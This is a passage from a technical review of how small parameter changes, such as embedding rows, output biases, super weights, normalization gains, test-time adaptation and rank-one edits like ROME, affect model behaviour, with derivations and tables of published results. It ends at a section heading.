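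The start marker seems to matter more in some models than in others. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports that swapping the marker with the 16th token of each text in Llama-2-7B only reduced the share of heads that used the first position as an attention sink from 93.2% to 91.8%. This fits the finding that almost any token in first position develops a massive activation. Gemma models depend more on the marker. When Owen and colleagues left it out, the massive activations disappeared in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models and shrank in three Gemma 3 models, and perplexity rose in all six.

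Training may explain part of the difference. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that a model trained with the marker always in first position lost its sink and much of its performance when run without the marker. It also found that models trained without a marker still formed a sink on the first token. But *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that Llama models, which also train with the marker always visible, rebuild the sink within their first few layers when the marker is missing.

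These experiments moved or removed the marker but did not change its embedding row. Llama has no biases, so each of its blocks returns zero when its input is zero. If the row were set to zero, the first token's residual vector would stay at zero through every layer and could never develop a massive activation. That would not necessarily make the model collapse, because the first full stop or line break can also carry a massive activation, and a token with a key of zero still receives some attention.

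In preliminary tests on BERT, Kovaleva and colleagues changed the outlier channels in every row of the input table at once. They reported no significant effect but gave no figures. BERT-base has about 30,500 tokens, so zeroing its two outlier channels in the input table changes about 61,000 numbers, far more than the 48 gains and biases whose removal nearly doubled the loss. In a separate check, the team zeroed selected channels in all three of BERT's input tables (for tokens, positions and text segments) and in the normalization that follows. The extreme values in later layers still appeared, so the input tables were not their source.

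### Changing an output row

Suppose a change to row $v$ of the output layer raises that token's logit by $\delta$ at some position. Every other token $w$ keeps its own logit but loses probability:

$$p'(w) = \frac{p(w)}{1+p(v)\,(e^{\delta}-1)}$$

For a token that originally had a probability of one in a million, the effect is:

| Change in the token's logit | Its new probability | Factor for all other tokens |
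|---:|---:|---:|
| Down to minus infinity | 0 | 1.000001 |
| +5 | 0.00015 | 0.9999 |
| +10 | 0.022 | 0.98 |
| +15 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| +20 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Lowering a rare token's score harms only the predictions where that token was the right one. Raising it far enough ruins all of them.

To raise a token's logit at every position, a change to its output row must point in a direction that the final vectors share. The logit moves by $\Delta w_v\cdot h$, where $\Delta w_v$ is the change to the row and $h$ is the normalized final vector. If $h$ varied freely from text to text, a random change would raise the logit about as often as it lowered it. But many models have extreme channels in the final vector that act much like a bias. If such a channel were always close to 10, adding 2 to the matching entry of one output row would raise that token's logit by about 20 at every position. Adding 20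 to one output bias, in a model that has them, would do the same, so by this algebra changing one parameter in the output layer is enough to make a model collapse.

### Adding one token

Developers often add tokens to a finished model, for example so that a name common in their texts counts as one token instead of three. The new token needs an output row, and that row can take over the model without any change to the old parameters. Let $Z=\sum_u e^{z_u}$ be the sum over the old vocabulary and $z_{\text{new}}$ the new token's logit. Hewitt (2021), in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, derived the new probability of each old token $v$:

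$$p'(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{Z+e^{z_{\text{new}}}} = p(v)\,\frac{Z}{Z+e^{z_{\text{new}}}}$$

A row of zeros gives $z_{\text{new}}=0$ in every context, so $e^{z_{\text{new}}}=1$. The damage then depends only on $Z$. If all 32,000 old logits are near −30,

$$Z\approx 32{,}000\times e^{-30}\approx 3.0\times10^{-9}, \qquad \frac{Z}{Z+1}\approx 3.0\times 10^{-9}$$

The new token gets 99.9999997% of the probability. The loss on ordinary text rises by 19.6 nats per token, which multiplies perplexity by about 330 million, even though the update fraction is zero.

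Now suppose one of the old logits is 15. Then $Z$ is at least $e^{15}\approx 3.3$ million, so the same row of zeros shrinks the old probabilities by less than one part in three million.

The intact model's probabilities don't show which case applies, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged. A model with logits near −30 can make exactly the same predictions as one with logits near 15. Multiple-choice tests can also miss the damage, because the probabilities of the old tokens all shrink by the same factor. A test that compares only the probabilities of the answer letters therefore gives the same score as before. For the same reason, forbidding the new token restores the old model's predictions exactly.

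Hewitt found both cases in practice. The standard software at the time gave new tokens small random rows, which behave much like rows of zeros. After Hewitt added three names from *The Lord of the Rings* to GPT-2 small, the model continued a sentence about dogs by repeating "Aragorn" and "Frodo". Hewitt calculated the KL divergence that a row of zeros would cause on Wikipedia text. It ranged from near zero to above 60 nats in GPT-2 small, depending on the context, but stayed near zero throughout in GPT-2 large.

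Some training methods make an intermediate case likely. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) describes z-loss, a penalty on $(\log Z)^2$ used in training several recent models to keep their logits from growing. If the penalty worked perfectly, $Z$ would equal 1. One new row of zeros would then receive half the probability at every position, and 100 such rows would receive 99%.

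### Starting values for new rows

Hewitt's remedy is to start the new row at the average $\mu$ of the $n$ old rows. Its logit is then the average of the old logits, and because the exponential function is convex,

$$e^{\mu\cdot h}=\exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_u z_u\Big)\le \frac1n\sum_u e^{z_u}=\frac{Z}{n}$$

Each old token therefore keeps at least $n/(n+1)$ of its probability, where $n$ is the number of old tokens. For 32,000 tokens, the KL divergence is at most about 0.00003 nats for any model and any context that does not yet contain the new token. The bound does not cover contexts that contain the new token, because its input row is still untrained.

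Hewitt tested the remedy by adding 100 common words to each of four models and training them for 500 steps on Wikipedia text. Three of the models adapted faster when the new rows started near the average. GPT-2 large, which a row of zeros would not have harmed, adapted equally well either way.

By 2026 it was standard practice to initialize new embedding rows with the average of the existing ones, according to *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026). Averaging protects the old predictions but gives the model no information about what each new token means. The paper proposes tying the new rows to meaningful language in a separate step before fine-tuning. *Token Distillation* (2025) trains the new input row until the model behaves as it did when the word was split into several tokens. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) takes the hidden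 state in which the model has put the word together and uses two learned maps to turn it into an input row and an output row.

Adding many tokens to a vocabulary can hurt a model even when the new rows have sensible starting values. Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, enlarged the vocabulary of an 8.3-billion-parameter Liquid AI model from about 64,000 tokens to about 125,000. They copied 63,151 rows unchanged and started each of the other 61,866 at the average of the rows for the old tokens it replaces. Before any further training, the average score on eight tests fell from 44.7 to 38.9, and accuracy on knowledge questions in Arabic fell from 51.4% to 32.9%.

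Hewitt's bound gives less protection here because, even if every new row had started at the average of the whole vocabulary, this many new rows could together take nearly half of the probability. A row that starts as the average of only two or three rows can take even more if those tokens are likely in the context. The expansion also splits texts differently, so the model has to use untrained input rows. The experiment does not separate these effects. Training only the new rows, with the rest of the model frozen, brought the average score back to 43.7, and training the whole model afterwards raised it to 48.3.

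### A change to 131 million parameters that does nothing

Adding the same vector $c$ to every output row has the opposite result. Each logit becomes

$$z'_v=(w_v+c)\cdot h = z_v + c\cdot h$$

The extra term $c\cdot h$ is the same for all tokens, so it cancels in the softmax:

$$p'(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}\,e^{c\cdot h}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}\,e^{c\cdot h}}=p(v)$$

If no entry of $c$ is zero, adding $c$ to every row changes all 131,072,000 parameters of Llama-2-7B's output layer, 1.9% of the model. The functional change is zero on every text, however large $c$ is. Stollenwerk and colleagues and *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) both state this for the case where $c$ is minus the average row.

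Adding the same vector $c$ to every output row could still make a later vocabulary expansion very harmful. A suitable $c$ could lower all the logits of a healthy model to around −30 without changing its predictions. A new row of zeros, which gives a logit of 0, would then take nearly all the probability. A new row set to the average of the old rows would still be safe, because adding $c$ to every old row also adds $c$ to their average.

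A shared shift like this also arises during ordinary training. Hewitt guessed that large negative logits were an accident of optimization. Stollenwerk and colleagues cite later work that attributes the shift to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients.

Rounding makes the cancellation inexact, because computers store larger numbers with larger rounding errors. Stollenwerk and colleagues give an example with eleven logits, one of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first token should have a probability of 14.2%, but rounding its logit to 128, as bfloat16 does, lowers that to 9.1%. The cancellation also fails in Gemma 2, which replaces each logit $z$ with $30\tanh(z/30)$ before the softmax. A large shift would push all of that model's logits towards the same limit and flatten its predictions.

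### When one row does both jobs

Many models are "tied", meaning that they use one table for both input and output. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 as having separate tables. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters are tied, and the larger ones are not. In a tied model, changing a rare token's row also changes that token's score at every position, so the effect is no longer limited to inputs that contain the token. Adding the same vector to every row still leaves the softmax output unchanged, but it is no longer harmless because it also changes every token's input vector.

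Training also treats the two uses differently. The gradient of the loss with respect to output row $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v}=\big(p(v)-y_v\big)\,h$$

where $y_v$ is 1 if $v$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. Every output row therefore gets a gradient at every position, whereas an input row gets one only when its token is in the text. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, measured the consequences in OLMo-1B. In the version with separate tables, the output rows had moved much further from their starting values after 20,000 steps, with a cosine similarity of 0.56 to the originals compared with 0.87 for the input rows. They then compared these tables with the single table of the tied version, after fitting the best linear map between each pair. The tied table was closer to the output table (0.72) than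 to the input table (0.53). The two versions trained on somewhat different data, but GPT-Neo and Pythia, a similar pair of models, gave the same pattern.

The clearest measured damage from changing old rows comes from a tied model. While adapting the enlarged Liquid AI model, Smith and colleagues compared training only the new rows with training the whole table, keeping the rest of the model frozen in both cases.

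| Test | Only new rows trained | All rows trained |
|---|---:|---:|
| Knowledge questions, multiple choice (%) | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| The same in many languages (%) | 39.5 | 42.6 |
| Competition mathematics (%) | 49.4 | 27.6 |
| Mathematics in many languages (%) | 60.5 | 44.3 |
| Writing code (%) | 43.9 | 1.8 |
| Generated texts without endless repetition (%) | 92 | 19 |

The model could still choose between supplied answers but had largely lost the ability to write its own. Smith and colleagues think the old rows already matched the frozen layers and drifted during training, though they did not test this directly. The training data may have made the drift worse because it was mostly in languages that the old vocabulary covered poorly. Tokens common in English and code would rarely have been the correct next token, and training would have lowered their scores at each position where they were wrong.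 Because the input and output layers share one table, the experiment cannot show how much of the damage came from the input side.

Embedding rows may barely change even when they are allowed to train. In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, Santillana (2026) retrained a tied model of 1.1 billion parameters that almost never produced the marker that opens a tool call, which is a request to outside software. Where the marker belonged, its probability rose from between 0.00001 and 0.0001 to above 0.99 in the examples tested after retraining. Yet the marker's row had a cosine similarity of 0.999996 to the original, and 97.7% of the numbers in the embedding table were identical to the last bit, because the training steps were mostly too small to register in bfloat16. A token's logit is the dot product of its row and the final vector, and nearly all the change in the marker's logit came from the final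 vector.

### Errors in the stored tables

Few published studies directly measure the effect of damaging individual rows. Wang and colleagues excluded both vocabulary tables from their search for dangerous single bits, and Liu and Chen flipped bits only in the attention and feed-forward matrices. It is hard to find tests on a recent model that change only a start marker's row, a single output row or an output bias.

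Random errors spread over a whole table provide some evidence of how much damage it can tolerate. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in one component at a time of three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and tested the models on competition mathematics. The models tolerated the highest error rates in the input table, lower rates in the output layer, and the lowest in the attention and feed-forward matrices. The feed-forward matrices make up most of each model, so they receive the most flips at any given error rate. Comparing the input table with the output layer is fairer because they are the same size.

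The largest of the three models has 128,256 tokens and a width of 4,096. At an error rate of one in ten million, and with 16 bits per number, the expected number of flips in each table is

$$128{,}256\times 4{,}096\times 16\times 10^{-7}\approx 840$$

These flips damage at most 840 rows of the input table, or 0.7% of the vocabulary, and do not affect texts without the corresponding tokens. In the output layer, the model uses the same damaged rows in every prediction. Wen and colleagues suggest that the input table is robust because it does not change after training and the model uses it only once per token. The second reason is more convincing, since the first applies equally to all the other weights. At this error rate, damage to the output layer often made the models switch language or stop too early. Flips could cause both failures by raising the scores of a few wrong tokens, such as foreign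 words or the end-of-text marker, but the study did not trace individual flips.

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* instead ranks the output layer as the most vulnerable component, with a score above 0.18 in Qwen3-0.6B, far above the attention and feed-forward blocks. The two studies measure different things. The GPU study simulates temporary errors and counts only those that changed a component's output. Its score is the share of those errors that also changed the model's answer. Later layers can absorb an error from an attention block, but the output layer has no later layers to absorb its errors.

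## Training only a few chosen weights, gains or biases

Training moves weights in a direction that lowers the loss, while zeroing a weight or flipping one of its bits changes the model without regard to the loss. Training should therefore be safer, even when it changes very few weights, and it often is. Researchers have adapted models well by training 0.015% of the parameters. But they have also ruined one model by training a hundred weights, and others by training gains and biases on unlabelled data.

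### Training at super weight positions

If a model depends so heavily on its super weights, training only those might be an efficient way to adapt it. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. They ranked the models' weights and trained only the top 100 to 8,192. In further runs, they also trained the eight entries surrounding each chosen weight in its matrix. Every run made three passes over 2,251 easy science questions at a learning rate of 0.0001. The table shows accuracy on 2,376 other questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

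| Trained weights | Numbers trained | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 60.65% | 73.3% |
| Super weight positions | 100 | 25.30% | 26.3% |
| | 1,000 | about 25% | 26.1% |
| | 4,096 | 26.30% | 26.1% |
| | 8,192 | about 25% | about 25% |
| Super weight positions and neighbours | about 900 | 24.96% | 26.3% |
| | about 9,000 | 25.59% | 26.1% |
| | about 36,864 | 25.59% | 26.1% |
| Random positions in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18% | not tested |
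| Low-rank update to the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% | not tested |

Training 100 weights, or 0.000008% of OLMo-1B, was enough to reduce its accuracy on one test to the level of guessing. Accuracy fell similarly on a second test, working out what a pronoun refers to, where guessing gives 50%. It dropped from 61.6% to 53.2% with 100 trained weights and to 50.7% with 1,000.

Training only the chosen positions lowered the training loss but greatly increased perplexity on held-out data. With the largest set of neighbours, even the training loss rose, from 2.00 to 201.92. Several OLMo-7B runs ended at exactly the same accuracy despite training very different numbers of weights. That could happen if each damaged model gave the same answer to every question, but the paper does not report the individual answers.

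There was little reason to expect the neighbouring weights to help, because the order of the hidden units in a feed-forward block is arbitrary. Shuffling the units does not change the model's function as long as the matrices on both sides get the same shuffle, so weights in adjacent columns are no more closely related than weights in distant ones.

### The proposed explanation

Subramanian and colleagues begin their explanation of the result with earlier evidence that fine-tuning needs only a small number of directions in parameter space, each of which mixes very many parameters. If those directions are random, training $k$ single weights out of $N$ captures on average $k/N$ of them. For 8,192 weights in OLMo-1B, that is about 0.0006%. This argument applies to any choice of weights, so, as they acknowledge, it predicts a poor result but not a collapse.

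For the collapse itself they propose a feedback loop. A weight $W_{jk}$ in the down-projection has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{jk}} = \delta_j\,x_k$$

where $x_k$ is the hidden unit that the weight multiplies and $\delta_j$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to output channel $j$. A super weight multiplies an extreme $x_k$, so its gradient is large. The large gradient causes a large update, which raises the error and makes the next gradient larger still. They offer this as a mechanism, not a proof.

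The trained weights changed by 8.19% on average and 30.89% at most, and 35.5% of them changed by more than 10%. The paper contrasts this with an average change of 0.15% under a low-rank update, but that change was measured in the attention matrices, at the same row and column numbers, so the two averages describe different weights.

The size of the changes is also a weak explanation by itself. The training algorithm was a version of Adam, whose scaling keeps a large gradient from producing a large step. Each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. Three passes over the data in batches of 16 make about 422 steps, which allows a total movement of about

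$$422 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.042$$

The chosen weights had an average size of 0.206, so this limit is about 20% of a typical chosen weight and a larger percentage of smaller ones, which is consistent with the reported changes. Training random weights did no harm, even though they could have moved just as far. That movement would also be a far greater percentage of an ordinary weight, since the chosen weights were on average 58 times as large as their neighbours.

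As with bit flips, the input multiplies any change in a weight, so the same change has a larger effect when the input is larger. A step that is reasonable for an ordinary hidden unit can be a hundred times too large for one with an extreme activation. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Subramanian and colleagues measured activations of up to 233 times the layer's average, though in most layers the typical ratio was between 5 and 10.

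Their theory also predicts that the loss curves much more sharply at super weights, in proportion to the square of this ratio. Measurements at 240 pairs of positions in the same Qwen model gave only weak support. The curvature at a candidate super weight was on average 2.48 times that at a random position, and in one case 74.5 times, but the median ratio was 0.86, so the loss at a typical candidate was no more sharply curved than elsewhere. In a second appendix, they argue that the optimizer automatically protects super weights by taking smaller steps there. This holds for an optimizer that divides by curvature, but they acknowledge that Adam does not.

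### What the experiment leaves open

As with the zeroing test, the paper gives two accounts of how the positions were chosen. One is that they were chosen by size, and the other is that they came from the list Yu and colleagues compiled from activation spikes. That list has two positions for OLMo-1B and four for OLMo-7B, too few to fill even the smallest set of 100. Subramanian and colleagues' own search found only 58 positions in OLMo-1B that ever produced a leading spike in 1,000 passages, so at least 42 of the 100 trained weights, and over 99% of the 8,192, were not among those 58.

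Most of the trained weights were probably just large, and zeroing thousands of large weights in Llama-7B had done almost no harm. The whole collapse may have come from a few real super weights in each set, or from moving many large weights together. The random control weights also may not come from the same matrices as the chosen ones. The paper's methods section describes a search through all attention and feed-forward matrices, in which only 52 of the 100 largest weights were in down-projections.

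The control was also run only once. Its gain of 3.5 points over the intact model means little, because other results in the paper vary by more than that. One table lists 66.88% for a low-rank update to OLMo-1B's attention matrices, while ten seeds of what appears to be the same method average 62.90%, with a standard deviation of 0.45. For OLMo-7B the two figures are 77.3% and 66.05%, and the second is below the intact model's 73.3%. Random seeds can hardly explain such gaps, so something else about the runs must have differed. The gap between 64% and 25% is large enough to remain credible despite this variation, but it comes from one comparison in one model.

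Subramanian and colleagues froze parts of a low-rank update to the attention matrices, at row and column numbers that matched super weights in the down-projections. Average accuracy stayed the same, but this is limited evidence about super weights because the frozen parts were in different matrices. The freeze also may not have taken effect in the ten OLMo-7B runs, since every prediction in all ten was identical with and without it. Freezing 39,520 trained numbers would normally change at least a few answers.

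The most important gap is the learning rate, because the paper reports only one. With a learning rate of zero, OLMo-1B would keep its 60.65%, so small enough steps cannot make it collapse. The open question is whether any step size improves the model. A decisive rerun would compare three sets of positions in the same down-projections:

- only the weights whose zeroing makes the model collapse
- equally large weights, without those
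- small weights that multiply the same hidden units as the super weights

Each set of weights would need to be trained in both models, with about ten seeds and learning rates spanning several orders of magnitude. If training the small weights also failed, the cause would be the extreme activation, not the size of the weight. If the super weights trained successfully with smaller steps, they would be hard to train but not untrainable. After a failed run, restoring only the true super weights to their original values would show how much of the damage came from them.

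### Bias-only and normalization-only tuning

Earlier work had successfully trained only a small set of critical parameters. For example, BitFit, introduced by Ben Zaken and colleagues, trains only the biases. In *LayerNorm*, ValizadehAslani and Liang (2024) compared BitFit with training only the last LayerNorm of each layer in BERT-large. They chose LayerNorm partly because Kovaleva and colleagues had found that setting a few of its gains and biases to zero badly damages BERT.

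The table shows the average of nine GLUE test scores, and the score on a small test of whether one sentence implies another.

| Trained part of BERT-large | Parameters | Share | Average | Implication |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole model | 333,581,314 | 100% | 80.9 | 70.6 |
| Biases | 274,434 | 0.082% | 79.9 | 68.7 |
| LayerNorm gains and biases | 51,202 | 0.015% | 79.2 | 68.2 |
| Random parameters | 51,202 | 0.015% | 75.7 | 56.2 |

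LayerNorm tuning trained about one parameter in 6,500 and scored less than two points below full training. Training randomly chosen parameters also worked on most tasks, though less well, which agrees with the random control in OLMo-1B. The 51,202 parameters trained in LayerNorm tuning include a new output layer of 2,050 parameters for choosing between two answers, so some of the learning happened there.

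ValizadehAslani and Liang estimated each parameter's importance from its squared gradients, and LayerNorm ranked highest among BERT's components. Training only the most important part of LayerNorm often worked about as well as training all of it. These results show that critical parameters can be trained, but the study did not test training only the outlier channels whose removal is so harmful.

They also chose the learning rate separately for each method and task, from four values. The values for the small sets ranged from 0.0001 to 0.001, about ten to twenty times those for full training. Qi, Ruan and colleagues (2022) likewise found in *Parameter-Efficient Tuning on Layer Normalization for Pre-trained Language Models* that LayerNorm tuning sometimes needs a higher learning rate than other methods. If super weights need a lower learning rate than ordinary weights, no single rate will suit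 all sparse training.

Qi and colleagues trained gains and biases in two BERT models and in GPT-2 Medium. The BERT figures below are averages over eight language-understanding tests. The GPT-2 score measures the word overlap between the model's summaries of conversations and human-written ones.

| Model | Whole model | Biases only | LayerNorm only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-large | 79.9 | 74.8 (0.07%) | 76.1 (0.03%) |
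| BERT-base | 76.3 | 72.2 (0.08%) | 74.3 (0.04%) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44.7 | 39.3 (0.09%) | 42.8 (0.03%) |

Scores fall further below full training here, by two to four points for LayerNorm tuning, but no model came close to collapse. On one set of common-sense questions, BERT-base scored higher with LayerNorm tuning (58.5) than with full training (50.2).

### What a changed attention bias can do

Bias-only tuning now applies to fewer models because many no longer have biases. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) lists 18 recent language models, 13 of which have none. The other five, all Qwen2.5 models, have biases only on queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5-7B has 129,024 of these bias parameters, about 0.002% of the model.

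The three kinds of bias act very differently. Suppose training adds a vector $\delta$ to one of them.

- **Query bias.** The score between the current token and token $s$ changes by $\delta\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, before any rotation. Tokens whose keys point along $\delta$ get more attention, so the effect depends on the text.
- **Key bias.** The score changes by $q_t\cdot\delta/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. This is the same for every token $s$, so it cancels in the softmax and nothing happens. In models that rotate queries and keys by position, such as Qwen2.5, the change differs between positions and no longer cancels.
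- **Value bias.** Attention weights total 1, so the block's output changes by exactly $W_O\delta$, at every position of every text.

*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) draws the same conclusions for models without rotation, and adds that training cannot distinguish the value biases from a single bias on the attention output. BERT-large, which has no rotation, has 24 layers with 1,024 key biases each, so 24,576 of the biases trained in bias-only tuning, about 9%, cannot affect the model.

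Changing a value bias shifts the attention output by a constant vector, but the feed-forward block then processes the shifted vector together with the rest of the residual stream. Gröger and colleagues prove that no change to a transformer block's attention parameters, whether biases or weights, can shift the whole block's output by the same nonzero vector for every input.

The proof assumes that some change produces a constant shift $b$, then multiplies all the input vectors by a growing factor. RMSNorm removes the factor, so the attention output stays the same while the residual stream around it grows. Eventually the shift is too small relative to the residual stream to affect the feed-forward block, so attention alone must add $b$. For the total shift to be $b$ at ordinary scales as well, the feed-forward block's output must never change when its input moves along $b$. Since that output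 does not depend on the input's scale either, it would have to be the same for every input, which is not true of any useful block.

The theorem rules out an exactly constant effect but doesn't limit how much harm or good a bias can do. It covers all nonzero vectors, including many that no real text produces, so the effect could still be nearly constant on real text. It applies to 16 of the 18 models; the exceptions are two Gemma 2 models, which also normalize each block's output. To get a constant shift, Gröger and colleagues add a new trained vector after each block. This method matched a low-rank update in average accuracy (74.6% against 74.5%).

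### Test-time adaptation: when there are no labels

In all the successful examples above, the training data included the right answers. Test-time adaptation trains a model while it is in use, on inputs without labels. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced a widely used method for image classifiers. It trains only the gains and biases of the normalization layers, less than 1% of the parameters, to make the model more confident. The loss is the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

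$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability. The reasoning is that confident predictions are more often right.

On ImageNet-C, a test of photographs with noise, blur and other corruptions, Tent lowered the error rate to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% from recomputing only the normalization statistics. On a smaller test with ten classes, at the strongest level of corruption, Tent lowered the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. Tent failed in one transfer, raising the error rate of a model trained on handwritten digits from 71.3% to 79.8% on photographs of house numbers.

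Tent trains so few parameters partly to avoid overfitting and catastrophic collapse, according to *MixTTA* (2026). Wang and colleagues also recognised that a model could reach zero entropy on a single image by assigning all probability to one class. They expected to prevent this by training shared parameters on whole batches. But a model that assigns all probability to the same class for every image also has zero entropy, and shared biases make that solution easy to reach.

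A gradient step on the entropy pushes each logit $z_k$ in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k}=p_k\,(\log p_k+H)$$

For the most probable class this is never negative, and it is positive unless the model is completely undecided or completely certain. The step therefore favours whichever class is already ahead, right or wrong. Suppose noise makes a model answer "cat" slightly too often. Training then raises the score of "cat" for those images. Because all images use the same gains and biases, this can also raise the "cat" score for pictures of dogs and trucks, and the model starts to classify some of them as "cat" too. In the next batch it predicts "cat" even more often, so training pushes further in the same direction. Training with labels would counteract these errors, but without labels the process can continue until the model classifies every image as "cat" with certainty,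 at which point the gradient is zero and training stops.

In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) observed that as a model began to give all images the same class, its gradients suddenly grew and then shrank almost to zero. They tested Tent on strongly corrupted ImageNet images under three difficult conditions: images sorted by class, one image at a time, and a mixture of 15 corruptions. The models were two versions of the ResNet-50 image network and a vision transformer, ViT-Base. The table shows their accuracy; random guessing would give 0.1%.

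| Model | No adaptation | Sorted by class | One at a time | Mixed corruptions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 18.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 30.6% | 22.0% | 21.5% | 13.4% |
| ViT-Base, LayerNorm | 29.9% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 16.5% |

Some of the harm in the first row comes from batch normalization's statistics rather than the trained gains and biases. Batch normalization computes its means and variances from the current batch, and a single image or a batch from one class gives poor estimates. The other two designs normalize each image separately, so their failures come from the training itself.

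ViT-Base has 25 LayerNorms with 768 gains and 768 biases each, or 38,400 of its roughly 86 million parameters. In tests that differed only in their data, training this 0.04% raised accuracy by 17 points on images sorted by class, lowered it by 13 points on the mixture, and raised it from 53.8% to 70.2% on a milder mixture. The 17-point gain is an average: accuracy on the sorted images rose from 29.1% to 54.4% for one kind of blur but fell from 6.7% to 1.4% for one kind of noise.

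*ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two shortcuts that lower the entropy of a model's predictions. One is making all the logits larger, which leaves the answers unchanged and only makes the model overconfident. Enlarging the gains of a final normalization has this effect. The other is aligning the logits with one dominant class, which destroys the model's accuracy. The risk of collapse is higher for weaker models, whose predictions are a less reliable guide.

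Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, give a mathematical account of the last stage. If every image in a batch has the same most probable class, and the average entropy is $\bar H$, then the average probability $\bar p$ of that class satisfies

$$\bar p \ge e^{-\bar H}$$

An average entropy of 0.1 thus means that the class has at least 90% of the probability. The theorem assumes that one class already leads on every image, so it does not explain how that lead arises. Kang and Guo point out that corruption makes the model's internal vectors for different images more alike, which tends to favour one class. In one test with noise, the vectors' average cosine similarity rose from 0.79 to 0.92.

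The experiments used models that classify a picture by comparing it with the class names. Tent collapsed on some corruptions for six of the seven models. The figures below are averages over only those corruptions, on data with ten equally common classes.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after Tent | Share of images in one class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 43.7% | 23.1% | 80.1% |
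| SigLIP | 40.6% | 26.4% | 76.9% |
| EVA-CLIP | 73.8% | 44.2% | 60.7% |
| ConvNeXt-CLIP | 58.8% | 31.4% | 72.8% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 35.1% | 12.1% | 95.8% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 42.5% | 13.0% | 94.6% |

The seventh model, MetaCLIP, improved from 75.9% to 84.5% across all 15 corruptions. Even CLIP ViT-B/16 improved slightly over the full set, from 61.2% to 62.0%, because its gains on weather effects, digital distortions and blur together outweighed its collapse on noise.

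*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) describes entropy minimization as still the most common approach to test-time adaptation. The standard protection against collapse is to leave out images with uncertain predictions. Niu and colleagues combined this filter with a search for parameter values around which the loss is flat. On the sorted images, the two measures raised ViT-Base's average accuracy from 47.6% to 54.5%, but the model still collapsed on snow and frost. They then added a reset that restores the original gains and biases when the average entropy becomes low enough to suggest collapse. This raised accuracy on snow from 19.7% to 49.1%, and the overall average to 58.2%. Limiting the size of the gradients worked poorly, because a limit strict enough to prevent collapse also prevented most of the learning.

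Other remedies change the loss. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) adds a penalty on representations that favour one class. Kang and Guo add a term that keeps the average prediction of each batch close to an estimate of how common each class is. Tent had lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on corrupted images from 43.7% to 23.1%. Training only normalization gains and biases with Kang and Guo's term instead raised accuracy to 70.2% on the same corruptions.

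## Low-rank updates that train few numbers but change many weights

### Fifteen thousand numbers, 45 million entries

Training a gain, a bias or a single weight changes only the numbers being trained. A low-rank update changes far more. Take one down-projection of Llama-2-7B, with 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, and add the simplest low-rank update, one of rank one:

$$W' = W + a\,b^\top, \qquad a\in\mathbb{R}^{4096},\quad b\in\mathbb{R}^{11008}$$

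The vectors $a$ and $b$ together contain 15,104 numbers, equivalent to 0.0002% of the model's parameter count. The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ changes by $a_j b_k$, so if neither vector contains a zero, all 45,088,768 entries change. The update fraction is therefore 0.67%, with 2,985 weights altered for every number trained. A rank-32 update would train 483,328 numbers and alter the same 45 million entries.

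Neither count shows what happens to a token. If $x$ is the vector of hidden units for that token, the matrix now returns

$$W'x = Wx + a\,(b\cdot x)$$

The update always changes the output along the direction $a$. The product $b\cdot x$ sets the size of the change for each token, and it can be close to zero for most tokens.

### How ROME edits one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single fact in a finished model. It can, for example, make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. ROME treats the down-projection of one middle layer as a memory. The hidden units at the last token of the subject ("Needle") form a key $k$, and the matrix's output $Wk$ is the value stored under it. ROME first searches for a new value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and then writes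 it into the matrix:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

Here $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$. $W'$ changes the outputs for ordinary text less, in mean square, than any other matrix that returns $v_*$ for this key. ROME averages the key over many short random prefixes placed before the subject so that the edit works in different contexts.

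### When one edit makes a model collapse

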